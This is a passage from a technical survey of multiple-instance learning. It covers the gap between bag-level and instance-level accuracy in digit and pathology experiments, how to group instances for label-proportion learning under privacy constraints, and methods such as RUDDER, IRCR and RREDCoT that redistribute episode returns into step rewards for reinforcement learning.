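Conjunctive pooling cannot always recover the true instance labels. In a counterexample from Sabato and Tishby, every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, so every bag label is positive and no pooling function could tell the two kinds of instance apart. The theorem about conjunctive pooling does not contradict this, because Jang and Kwon define the instance problem as predicting the bag's label from a single instance. Under the any-positive rule, that target is wrong for every negative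 instance in a positive bag.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. They used bags of ten handwritten digits with four possible labels, such as "contains both a 1 and a 7", and measured AUC for bags and for single digits.

| Network | Pooling | AUC, bags | AUC, instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | attention | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Loss-Attention | attention | 0.957 | 0.795 |
| SA-AbMILP | attention | 0.955 | 0.546 |
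| Attention MIL | attention | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Conjunctive MIL | conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |
| Additive MIL | additive | 0.918 | 0.809 |

TransMIL was the best network for bags and the worst for instances. Only conjunctive pooling did as well on instances as on bags, although its F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms, was 0.64 on instances and 0.79 on bags. When Jang and Kwon made the attention weights more even, additive pooling's AUC on instances rose from 0.77 to 0.85, as one would expect if the influence of the rest of the bag causes the poor performance on instances.

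Information can also pass between instances before pooling. Jang and Kwon tested this on records of web traffic over time, where the task was to find the time points responsible for a series' label. A recurrent network processes a series in order, so its features for each time point also contain information about earlier ones. Using these features to score time points lowered ranking quality from 0.68 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Using them only to compute attention weights raised it to 0.71. A network that scores each step of an episode from everything that came before it could have the same weakness.

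### Tissue slides

*LadderMIL*, by Wu, Qiu and colleagues, reports results for bags and instances on three datasets. The first is CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients on which experts have marked the tumours. For the second, the researchers assembled artificial slides from 100,000 small images of bowel tissue and labelled each slide by whether it contained tumour and lymphoid tissue. The third uses the same kind of digit bags as Jang and Kwon. The paper compares a baseline attention network, CLAM-SB, with two methods that add training on instances.

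| Data | Method | AUC, bags | AUC, instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | Attention only | 0.905 | 0.717 |
| CAMELYON16 | WENO | 0.949 | 0.790 |
| CAMELYON16 | Self-distillation | 0.953 | 0.940 |
| Bowel tissue | Attention only | 0.997 | 0.338 |
| Bowel tissue | WENO | 1.000 | 0.537 |
| Bowel tissue | Self-distillation | 1.000 | 0.605 |
| Digits | Attention only | 0.924 | 0.476 |
| Digits | WENO | 0.921 | 0.798 |
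| Digits | Self-distillation | 0.925 | 0.865 |

On bowel tissue, the attention network labelled almost every slide correctly but ranked single patches worse than chance, probably in part because its training did not make the attention scores distinguish three classes of tissue. On CAMELYON16, where the only classes are tumour and no tumour, the gap between slide and patch performance is smaller but still large.

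The figures for CAMELYON16 slides need some caution because the networks' scores differ between two of the paper's experiments, although both show an improvement with self-distillation. In the second experiment, which tests the parts of LadderMIL separately, the same attention network has an AUC of 0.755 without self-distillation and 0.847 with it.

The heat maps in *LadderMIL* show that a patch can influence a prediction without being positive. The model had to predict whether a breast tumour was ER-positive, meaning that its cells have oestrogen receptors. A histopathologist with 25 years' experience, one of the paper's authors, examined the maps. On one ER-negative slide, the attention network gave high weights to tumour cells, which are the right cells to examine, but still got the receptor status wrong. The full LadderMIL network got it right, but also gave high weights to connective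 tissue and inflammatory cells. These may carry useful information about the tumour, so a high weight does not always mean that a patch contains tumour.

### The case for trusting the scores

Most defenders of instance scores accept that plain attention is a poor guide, and they change the model instead. In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) at the pathology company PathAI proposed additive pooling so that each region's contribution to the prediction could be computed exactly. They report that it predicts about as well as other MIL models. The main comparison in *LadderMIL* supports this for CAMELYON16, where the additive network had a slide AUC of 0.739 against 0.755 for CLAM-SB. In the digit experiment, however, it had the worst bag-level performance of the networks tested.

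Javed and colleagues argued for additive pooling partly because its scores are, by their proof, proportional to Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a result fairly among contributors. Jang and Kwon reply that the proof treats aᵢhᵢ as a feature of instance i alone, although aᵢ depends on the whole bag. Even without that proof, the scores add up to the prediction, which helps in finding a network's faults. If a network relied on harbour walls to detect boats, an additive heat map would correctly show large contributions from the walls, though it would be wrong about where the boats were.

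Self-distillation, the method in the table, trains the network on instances directly. The network first learns from slide labels alone. The program then ranks each slide's patches by attention, gives the top 5% the slide's label, and trains the same network to classify them. This share rises by one percentage point, up to 20%, whenever results on validation slides stop improving. The older method, WENO, instead uses attention scores as targets for a separate instance classifier. On CAMELYON16, self-distillation raised the instance AUC by 0.22, compared with 0.07 for WENO.

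The labels that self-distillation assigns can be badly wrong when positives are rare. If 1% of a slide's patches are tumour, at least four in five of the top 5% are healthy, yet the network trains on all of them as tumour. Like the pseudo-labels used with proportions, these labels also reinforce any mistake the network has already learned.

Peng and Zhang minimise their estimate of the instance loss, which avoids assigning labels to instances. They tested this method on three image datasets and one text dataset, with bags of one to nine instances, and report instance predictions similar to those of a model trained on instance labels. They used squared error because, with log loss, a flexible network could push the estimate far below zero. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in learning from proportions.

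Instance scores can be more accurate than bag predictions. Zankov and colleagues trained a network on bags of five handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 3. The network labelled 96% of test bags correctly and identified the key digit with 99% accuracy. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) instead introduces methods that explain any trained MIL model from outside, and reports up to 30% higher accuracy in interpretation than models designed to be interpretable.

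The digit results come from artificial bags in which the other members were other digits, so no irrelevant object always accompanied the key digit. Real bags don't guarantee this. Möllers, Sextro and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* that real datasets often have only a few dozen labelled bags, and that MIL networks are then especially prone to overfitting and learning shortcuts. Bag labels may not show whether a particular network has done either, so someone has to label instances to check.

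### How many instance labels a check needs

Instances in negative bags don't need to be labelled by hand, since any patch that a network flags in a healthy slide is a false alarm. The labels worth collecting by hand are in positive bags, where false alarms may be more common because negatives such as harbour walls appear there.

Suppose we want to know what share of flagged patches are really tumour. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

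n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

labels on randomly chosen flagged patches. If the share is near 90%, about 140 labels give it to within 5 percentage points, and about 865 give it to within 2.

Measuring how much tumour the network misses takes more labelling. Estimating the share of tumour patches it finds, with the same 5-point margin, requires about 140 patches known to be tumour. If 1% of patches are tumour, a pathologist would have to label about 14,000 random patches to find that many.

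Sampling flagged and unflagged patches separately can require far fewer labels. Suppose the positive slides have a million patches and the network flags 10,000 of them. If 90% of a sample of 140 flagged patches are tumour, the network has found about 9,000 tumour patches. If the pathologist then labels 3,000 random unflagged patches and finds no tumour, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the unflagged patches, or 990, are tumour. The network has then found roughly 90% or more of the tumour patches, and the check took 3,140 labels. If any of the 3,000 are tumour, the estimate of what the network missed rises.

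A rougher check needs fewer labels. By a standard approximation, 100 random tumour patches and 100 random healthy ones would estimate an AUC of 0.94 to within about 0.03 and one of 0.72 to within about 0.07. That would be precise enough to distinguish the self-distilled network from the attention network on CAMELYON16.

All these figures assume that the labelled patches are independent, but patches from the same slide tend to resemble one another. If the pathologist labels b patches per slide, and the network's errors within a slide have correlation ρ, the number of labels must be multiplied by 1 + (b − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.2 and ten patches per slide, the 140 labels become about 390, from 39 slides. With 100 patches per slide, they become about 2,900, from 29 slides. Labels are therefore far more informative when spread over many slides than when they cover a few slides completely.

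## Choosing which instances to group together

Sometimes a person can choose the bags before anyone collects or releases labels. An advertising platform that knows which clicks led to purchases can decide which clicks to combine in each report. A researcher with a million unlabelled records and money for 10,000 labels can split the records into 10,000 bags and have an annotator label one random member of each. In both cases the bags need a minimum size, k, because otherwise the best choice would be to put each instance in its own bag.

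### Similar labels together

Since the instance-level loss gives every member of a bag the same target, it does the least harm when the members have similar labels. In *PriorBoost*, Javanmard and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression. Apart from a factor that does not depend on the grouping, the squared error in the learned weights is at most

(sum over all instances of (expected label − average expected label in its bag)²) + noise term.

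If there are at least as many bags as features, the noise term does not depend on the grouping either. The best grouping by this measure puts instances with similar expected labels in the same bag, with at least k instances per bag. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* proves that the same criterion applies when the bag label is the label of one random member.

Suppose six instances have expected labels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and must be split into two bags of three. The table compares two ways to group them. For the last column, the model fits a straight line to the bag averages, using the expected label as its only feature, so the correct slope is 1.

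| Bags | Bag averages | Sum of squared differences | Learned slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

For the instance with an expected label of 0.9, the first grouping leads to a prediction of 0.87 and the second to 0.54.

Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 turns the second grouping into the first. Whenever the bag with the lower average contains an instance with a higher expected label than an instance in the other bag, swapping the two reduces the sum. The best bags are therefore consecutive runs in a list sorted by expected label. If all bags must have size k, the platform can sort the instances and cut the list after every k instances.

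The error from sorted bags goes away with more data, unlike the shrinkage from random bags. The bound on this error falls roughly in proportion to k/n, because neighbours in a longer sorted list are closer together.

### What the bag-level loss needs

A linear model trained with the bag-level loss in effect treats each bag as one data point, with the bag's average features and average label. The grouping matters because the average features must vary enough between bags to estimate the effect of every feature.

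Grouping instances by label can average out the feature differences a learner needs to identify the correct rule. Suppose each instance has two features, and its label is their sum. The instances (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the label 2, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the label 4. Bags of equal labels have average features of (1, 1) and (2, 2), so a learner cannot tell whether the label is the sum of the features or twice the first one. If one bag instead contains (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the other contains (0, 2) and (1, 3), the average features are (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). Both bags then have an average label of 3, and among rules that give each feature a fixed weight, only the sum fits.

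*Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* compares groupings by the *condition number* of their bag averages, which measures how much more the averages spread in the direction where they vary most than in the direction where they vary least. A lower number is better, and calculating it requires no labels. The paper's error bound is loose, since it grows with the number of bags even though more bags should help. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing groupings than for predicting the error.

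Finding the grouping with the lowest condition number is difficult, so the paper recommends clustering instances by their features. In a linear model, instances with similar features also have similar expected labels, so clustering suits both losses. The table shows the paper's results on 50,000 artificial instances with 32 features, measured as the squared error in the weights and averaged over 15 runs.

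| Loss and bag label | Bag size | Similar features | Similar labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-level, average label | 10 | 0.0082 | 0.0458 | 0.0099 |
| Bag-level, average label | 50 | 0.0392 | 0.0629 | 0.0423 |
| Instance-level, one member's label | 10 | 0.0088 | 0.0072 | 0.0085 |
| Instance-level, one member's label | 50 | 0.0388 | 0.0404 | 0.0419 |

For the bag-level loss, grouping by label was clearly the worst choice. Grouping by features was only slightly better than random grouping, but its advantage grew when the labels were noisier. With four times the noise and bags of 10, the error was 0.0147 for grouping by features and 0.0264 for random grouping.

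The instance-level results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Random bags of 10 should shrink the weights to a tenth of their true values, which would give an error of about 26 for weights drawn as the paper describes. The reported error is about 3,000 times smaller, so these rows are not a reliable test of the theorem.

### Learning the grouping in rounds

Sorting instances by expected label requires the very predictions that the learner is trying to make. The PriorBoost algorithm of Javanmard and colleagues gets around this by improving the bags and the model in turn:

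1. Split the data into equal parts.
2. Put the first part into random bags, obtain their average labels and train a model with the instance-level loss.
3. Use that model to predict labels for the next part, sort the instances by prediction and cut the list into bags.
4. Obtain the average labels of these bags, train a new model on this part alone and return to step 3.

Training on random bags makes the first model's predictions much too close together but keeps them in the same order, and sorting uses only the order. This probably explains why such a poor model is good enough to start the process, although Javanmard and colleagues do not make this argument.

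The PriorBoost paper tested the method on about a million artificial instances with eight features, in 256 rounds of 4,096 instances, with bag sizes from 1 to 64. PriorBoost reached the same test error as a model trained on individual labels for every bag size, even though the final model had only 64 average labels to learn from when bags held 64 instances. Random bagging used all the data at once, but its error rose with bag size. A version of PriorBoost that kept training on the bags from earlier rounds improved more slowly and ended with a higher error, because the early bags were poorly sorted. Results were similar for logistic regression with yes-or-no labels.

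However, the comparison used the instance-level loss for random bags too, and that loss makes random bags so harmful. With the bag-level loss, the formula given earlier implies that the same million instances in random bags of 64 would give an error of only about 0.000005 in predicting the true output, compared with a noise variance of 0.01. PriorBoost's advantage in this experiment is therefore mainly a reason to group carefully when a system has to use the instance-level loss.

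PriorBoost also needs a reasonable model to sort with. Javanmard and colleagues proved a bound with an extra term that grows with the mismatch between the predicted grouping and the ideal one, and more data does not remove that term. A model trained on public data could provide a better start and reduce the number of rounds. Fewer rounds could matter in advertising, where each round has to wait for purchases that may come days after a click.

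### What similar bags reveal

Grouping people with similar labels weakens the privacy that bags are meant to provide. Reporting only averages over at least k people gives *k-anonymity*, meaning that each reported label belongs to a group of at least k people. But if all ten people in a bag bought something, the reported share is 100%, which reveals everyone's label.

*Label differential privacy* is a stricter standard, which requires that changing one person's label change the probability of any released result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more protection. For yes-or-no labels, one person can change the average of a bag of k labels by at most 1/k, so adding random noise with an average size of 1/(kε) is enough. At ε = 0.3, the average size of the noise is about 3.3 for a single label, which hides the label almost completely, but only about 0.05 for a bag of 64.

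Grouping can also reveal labels. If a platform sorts people into bags by their actual labels, knowing someone's bag may be enough to infer their label. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* therefore adds noise to every label before sorting and to the bag labels afterwards. With 50,000 instances, 32 features and bags of 10, the noise added before sorting contributes over 100,000 times as much to the paper's error bound as the noise added afterwards. The paper notes that better private clustering methods could reduce the first contribution. Grouping by features avoids the need for noise before sorting, and so does PriorBoost, which sorts by predictions learned from earlier noisy averages and puts each person in only one bag.

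In their study of the two losses, Javanmard and colleagues found that when noise is added to the labels of random bags, the best bag size depends on the strength of the penalty on differences within a bag. Below a certain strength, the best size was one, and above it, the best size was five, the largest they allowed. With fewer instances per feature, the penalty had to be stronger before bags of five became best.

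Javanmard and colleagues found that, with yes-or-no labels, larger bags (up to the maximum of 64) gave PriorBoost better results at every privacy level. With bags of 64, the model was almost as good at ε = 0.3 as without noise. Random bagging got worse as bags grew. In a test with 64 features and ε = 1, PriorBoost's best bag size increased with the amount of data.

These results do not fully remove the conflict. If all 64 people in a bag are buyers, the noisy report will still be close to 100%, and anyone who sees it can guess that each of them bought something. Label differential privacy limits how much the report depends on any one person's label, but it does not prevent someone from inferring that label from the other 63. The experiments did not measure this, but it follows from the definition of label differential privacy.

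### Grouping the steps of an episode

The steps of an episode occur in a fixed order, so a designer cannot sort them into bags by reward, but may be able to divide the episode into segments and get a score for each. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, studied agents that receive one reward per segment, such as a score for each stretch of a drive between two checkpoints. This is ordinary reinforcement learning when each segment is a single step, and the agent receives only the return when one segment covers the whole episode.

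They proved that dividing each segment's reward among its steps does not change which policies are best, as long as the shares add up to the segment's reward. Even equal shares meet this condition, but they can hide the decisive steps and slow learning. In their experiments, dividing up the rewards became harder as segments grew longer, because each reward gave less detailed information. Their method still performed well on longer segments. It uses a network that predicts each step's reward using both earlier and later steps in the segment.

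Shorter segments therefore make learning easier but require more scores. A 200-step episode needs ten scores if the segments have 20 steps, and 40 if they have five. Tang and colleagues take the boundaries as given by the task and do not ask where a designer should put them. The rest of this section applies the earlier results to that question and to other ways of designing episodes. These applications are inferences that Tang and colleagues did not test.

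Where an episode is cut affects which wrong step rewards the scores can rule out. In the earlier example, steps A, C and D had true rewards of 3, 0 and −1, but rewards of 0, 0 and 2, or of −1, 4 and −1, gave the same return. A separate score for the first two steps would be 3, which rules out the first alternative but not the second. A score for A alone would rule out both. If the same states recur in many episodes, varying the cut between episodes could therefore rule out more wrong rewards than always cutting in the same place, without requiring more scores.

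If a learner divides each segment's score equally among its steps, the best places to cut are where the rewards change. Suppose six steps have rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6. Cutting after the fourth step gives every step its correct reward, while cutting after the third gives each of the last three steps a reward of 4. Choosing the best cuts requires knowing the rewards, which is the same circularity as in PriorBoost. The designer could try the same remedy and use the rewards learned in one round to choose the cuts for the next.

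Some scores make sense only for a whole bag. In *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, a health app decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity, and the reward is the user's commitment to being active that day. The paper does not assume that this reward is a sum of five parts, so dividing the day into smaller bags would require a new kind of measurement. The app does record how many steps the user takes in the 30 minutes after each decision, which is evidence about single decisions but not a reward.

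In a simulator, a designer can also save an intermediate state and restart from it many times. If half the runs begin with one action and half with another, and all continue with the same policy, the difference in average return shows which action is better from that state. If returns for each action have a standard deviation of 1, then 200 runs per action give a standard error of 0.1 for the difference. The difference includes the action's effect on later rewards, so it is not the reward for the step itself.

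A written solution allows something closer to replacing one member of a bag. The designer can take a correct proof, replace one line with a doubtful one and submit the whole proof to a checker. If a proof is wrong exactly when one of its steps is wrong, the checker's verdict labels the new line. Checking only the final answer would not work, because the answer is copied from the original proof and stays correct even if the new line is wrong. The new line must also establish the same result as the one it replaces. Otherwise, the later lines may no longer follow, and the checker may reject the proof even though the new line is sound.

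## Learning step rewards from episode returns

Most learners can't choose how to cut or restart their episodes, and have to work with one return for each. The basic method looks for a function r̂ that gives every state and action a reward, and minimises the bag-level loss for episodes,

E[(R − (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H)))²],

where R is the observed return of an episode of H steps and E averages over the recorded episodes. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give two examples of returns that really are sums: the distance a robot runs and the number of products made in a given time.

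A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps contain a million steps but only 1,000 returns, so many reward functions fit the data equally well. The loss also takes a lot of computation, because estimating one return means predicting a reward for every step in the episode. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed several replacements for the plain sum.

### Crediting a step with the change in a prediction

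In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the final return after every step, using the episode so far. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction. If g_t is the prediction after step t, and g₀ is zero, step t gets g_t − g_{t−1}, and these credits add up to the last prediction, g_H. Any gap between g_H and the actual return is added as an extra reward at the end, so the total equals the actual return. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps. In the version that *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes, the training loss combines the error of the final prediction with the errors after every earlier step.

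Suppose an agent plays a game of five steps and earns 10 points if it opens a chest. It finds the key in 40% of episodes, and in half of those it then takes the right-hand corridor, which leads to the chest. If it has the key and takes that corridor, it always opens the chest. The average return is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2. The table shows one successful episode, assuming that the predictions are exact and that the state records whether the agent has the key.

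| Step | True reward | Predicted return | RUDDER credit | Equal share | Equal share, averaged over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the start | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Picks up the key | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Carries the key to a junction | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Takes the right-hand corridor | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Opens the chest | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | | 10 | 10 | 6.4 |

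The credit of 2 for leaving the start is the average return, and every episode gets this credit. Opening the chest is the only step with a true reward, but it gets no credit because the outcome was already certain. The credits are one of many sets of step rewards that add up to the same return, and they are not meant to match the true rewards.

If the agent has the key but takes the left-hand corridor, the prediction drops from 5 to 0. The credits are then 2, 3, 0, −5 and 0, so finding the key still gets positive credit even though the episode failed. Splitting the return equally would give every step in that episode zero credit.

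After the agent finds the key, its later credits are equally likely to total +5 or −5, so they average zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER so that later credits always average zero, which lets an agent judge an action by its average immediate credit, without estimating the rewards still to come. They proved that a common way to estimate those rewards, which passes value back one step at a time, can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay.

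The credits depend on the agent's current policy. Once it has learned always to take the right-hand corridor, finding the key raises the prediction from 4 to 10, and taking the corridor earns no credit. Credits can also reflect luck. If the agent searches the same drawer in every episode and the key is there 40% of the time, the 3 points come from chance rather than from its choice. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) uses the same changes in expected outcome for programming agents and splits each into the effect of the agent's action and the effect of the tool's output.

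A network might also predict nothing useful until the last state reveals the outcome, which would put all the credit on the last step. To discourage this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave their network the differences between consecutive states instead of the states. Jia, Fang and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a reasoning model with a strict maximum.

In one test of RUDDER, an agent made 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid. Opening by moving up and then right lost the agent 50 points immediately but earned it 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening faster than the standard methods and the three kinds of reward shaping in the comparison.

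They also added RUDDER to PPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29. Winning 29 games would not be surprising if the two methods were equally good, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues report considerable gains in four games they selected for their long delays. They judged RUDDER by the resulting policies. Their only evidence about the credits themselves is an illustration from a bowling game, where the actions that steer the ball receive the credit.

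### Averaging the returns of episodes that contain a step

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) introduced *iterative relative credit refinement* (IRCR), which uses no reward network, in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. IRCR rescales episode returns to run from 0 to 1, then rewards each step with the average return of all past episodes that contain it. They interpret this as averaging the equal shares of uniform redistribution. The last column of the table shows these averages before rescaling.

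Multiplying that column by five gives 2, 5, 5, 10 and 10, which are RUDDER's predictions. The numbers match because the state records the key and each step has a fixed place in the episode. In this game, IRCR therefore rewards a step in proportion to the prediction, so carrying the key earns as much as finding it. RUDDER rewards a step with the change in the prediction.

The averages in the table total 6.4 instead of 10, so IRCR does not preserve the return. Gangwani and colleagues argue informally that the policy should improve as the program updates the averages, but leave a proof for future work. When states never repeat exactly, the program stores each step with its episode's return, and the network that estimates long-term value does the averaging.

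Gangwani and colleagues mainly tested IRCR on simulated walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with all of an episode's reward moved to its last step. The standard algorithm SAC learned nothing useful from these delayed rewards. It learned faster with IRCR's rewards than with those from a network fitted to the returns, although there were no results for the fitted network on three of the tasks. Gangwani and colleagues did not compare the learned rewards with the robots' true step rewards, but they plotted IRCR's rewards for an agent crossing a 50-by-50 grid. The rewards pointed in sensible directions along the route to the goal and were unreliable in the far corners, which the agent did not need to visit.

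### Estimating the sum from a random sample of steps

Ren and colleagues kept the squared error but replaced the full sum with an estimate. Their method, *randomized return decomposition*, picks K of the H steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the result by H/K. The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and squaring turns that variation into an extra term. The expected loss for an episode is

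(R − sum of all predicted rewards)² + H² × V × (H − K)/(K(H − 1)),

where V is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode.

Dividing by H² turns this into the interpolating loss of Javanmard and colleagues, with a penalty weight of ρ = (H − K)/(K(H − 1)). If K is 1, ρ is 1 and the method becomes uniform redistribution. If K equals H, ρ is 0 and there is no penalty. Ren and colleagues used K = 64 with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and ρ is about 0.015 for a 1,000-step episode.

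The penalty can still be large when one step earns all the reward. The true rewards in the chest game are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. If K is 2, four in ten samples include the last step and give a predicted return of 25, and the rest give 0. The average prediction is 10, which matches the true return, but the penalty is 150. Equal rewards of 2 per step would make the penalty zero, so the method is biased towards even rewards.

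On the MuJoCo robots, with 30 runs per task, randomized return decomposition generally learned faster than IRCR and RUDDER and ended with better policies. Removing the penalty made the results worse in most tasks. However, the robots earn much of their reward by moving forward at every step, so fairly even step rewards are close to the true ones. The result is weaker evidence for tasks in which a few steps decide the outcome. Ren and colleagues did not check the learned step rewards directly.

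### Scoring stretches of an episode

A score for a stretch of an episode does not have to be a sum of step rewards. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, trained a recurrent network, G, to score any run of consecutive steps. Training cuts each episode at a random point c and minimises

(R − G(steps up to c) − G(steps after c))².

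A second network then learns the reward for each state and action. Its target for step t is G(first t steps) − G(first t − 1 steps), so it learns the average of this difference over the ways of reaching the state. Without this network, the reward for a step would depend on the whole history. Performance fell in all four tasks where Lin and colleagues removed it.

One or five cuts worked best in all four tasks tested. With no cuts, G is trained only to predict whole returns, and nothing makes it divide them sensibly. With a cut after every step, the method becomes the plain sum.

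Lin and colleagues compared their method with RUDDER, IRCR and randomized return decomposition on seven MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. Their method beat RUDDER on all seven and learned faster than the other two on most, but was slightly behind them on a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up. For four robots, they also plotted learned and true step rewards against forward movement. Steps with more forward movement tended to get higher learned rewards. This suggests that the learned rewards rank steps in roughly the right order, but the plots do not measure how far the learned rewards are from the true ones.

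### Reasoning models and language-model agents

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) traces two methods for training language models to RUDDER's idea of return decomposition. RED redistributes reward over tokens, and SPA-RL uses a small network to estimate an agent's progress.

The most direct recent adaptation of RUDDER is *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with it. *RREDCoT* divides a written solution into segments and, after each one, uses the language model itself to calculate the probability of the correct answer and of a reference solution. A segment's credit is the change in these probabilities, so the method needs no separate LSTM. However, it needs the correct answer and usually a worked solution, which is much more information than a verdict on the whole episode.

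They compared it with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most popular algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO spreads each solution's reward evenly over its tokens. Both methods started from a model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 42.9% | 26.7% |
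| GRPO | 85.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| RREDCoT | 90.8% | 58.3% | 47.5% |

Each competition has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the differences between the two methods are small. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as GRPO, and GRPO might have done better if it had been trained for longer with the same amount.

Ielanskyi and colleagues checked RREDCoT's credits as well as its final accuracy. They had the model finish solutions many times from intermediate points and measured how often it succeeded. The credits correlated fairly well with these success rates, especially late in a solution. This check did not compare the credits with human judgements of whether each step is sound. Using a single reference solution can also distort the credits, because a promising start on a very different solution may lower the probability of the reference.

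Agents that take many actions before finishing a task present a similar problem, and recent methods differ in where they get the step scores.

- *T2SPO* (2026) estimates each step's progress from past successful episodes. It had higher overall success rates than GRPO in simulated household tasks and online shopping, and its tests include a direct check of how well it predicts the distance to success.
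- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, compare the returns of different actions from similar situations, and shrink the resulting credit when later events explain most of the variation. If only a quarter of the variation comes from the action, the credit keeps about a quarter of its size. They report consistent improvements with three language models on three sets of tasks.
- *AgentEvolver* (2025) has a language model read the whole episode and its final score, and label each step good or bad. The step labels therefore draw on that model's general knowledge, whereas return decomposition infers them by comparing many returns.

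Only some of these methods keep the total reward the same. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) redistributes a conversation's score over its turns with a potential function that is zero at both ends, so the total cannot change. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) also preserves the total, but moves the reward to earlier events that explain the outcome. *AttnSR* (2026) leaves the final reward in place and gives earlier steps additional positive or negative rewards based on the model's attention. The total equals the task's score only if these added rewards sum to zero.

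### Reward models built as multiple-instance learning

Early and colleagues explicitly treated episodes as bags. They used tasks in which a step's reward depends on the past, such as the one with the treasure and the key, and checked both the learned step rewards and the resulting policies against the true rewards.

They tested four networks. The first has no memory and adds up a reward for each state and action. The second uses an LSTM to predict the return, and the differences between successive predictions are afterwards taken as step rewards. This is much like RUDDER, except that training compares only the final prediction with the return. The third uses an LSTM to produce a reward at every step and adds these up. The fourth does the same but also gives the reward output direct access to the current state and action, so its memory only has to hold what matters from the past. The table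 shows the mean squared errors on the key task.

| Network | Error on returns | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, differences between predictions | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, sum of step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, sum with direct access | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The network that takes differences predicted held-out returns best, but its step rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the network that could not predict returns at all. Choosing the network with the lowest error on held-out returns would therefore have given step rewards ten times less accurate than the best network's.

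The difference also affected the agents. In a harder task, a spacecraft had to land, stay on its pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Agents trained with any of the three LSTM networks learned to land and stay, but only those trained with the direct-access network reliably learned to hover. In this task and one other, these agents did better than agents given the true rewards and the true hidden information. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for an agent to use, and that some errors in the rewards may have helped it learn.

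The returns in these experiments came from a program, not from people. To imitate unreliable human scores, Early and colleagues swapped some return labels between episodes. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the direct-access network did as badly as the memoryless network with correct labels.

### Learning costs from unsafe episodes

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, used MIL to learn which steps are dangerous. Their data contain 50 *non-preferred* episodes, which achieve a high return but break a safety limit, and 200 unlabelled episodes, some safe and some not. The bags here are sets of episodes, not single episodes. A bag drawn from the non-preferred data contains only unsafe episodes. A bag of K unlabelled episodes contains at least one safe episode with probability

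1 − (1 − α)ᴷ,

where α is the share of unlabelled episodes that are safe. If α is 20%, this probability is 83% for bags of eight and almost 100% for bags of 128, the size they used.

The any-positive rule defines these bags, with "safe" as the positive label, but the training loss uses an average. A network gives each state and action a cost between 0 and 1. The score S of a bag is the average total cost of its episodes, with later steps counting slightly less. Training minimises

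−log[exp(S_unsafe) / (exp(S_unsafe) + exp(S_unlabelled))],

which pushes the scores of unsafe bags above those of unlabelled ones. The agent then learns by imitating the unlabelled episodes, giving more weight to those with a low learned cost.

The bags hold short excerpts of five or ten steps instead of whole episodes, to save computation. An excerpt from an unsafe episode may be safe, so its label can be wrong, as in Blum and Kalai's reduction. Averaging over a large bag reduces the effect of these errors. Larger bags don't require more labels here, because the program can draw any number of bags from the same episodes.

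The table shows the safety cost of the trained policies, relative to a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Lower values are safer, and a value of zero matches the reference. T-REX compares single excerpts instead of bags.

| Task | Imitating all unlabelled episodes | T-REX | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
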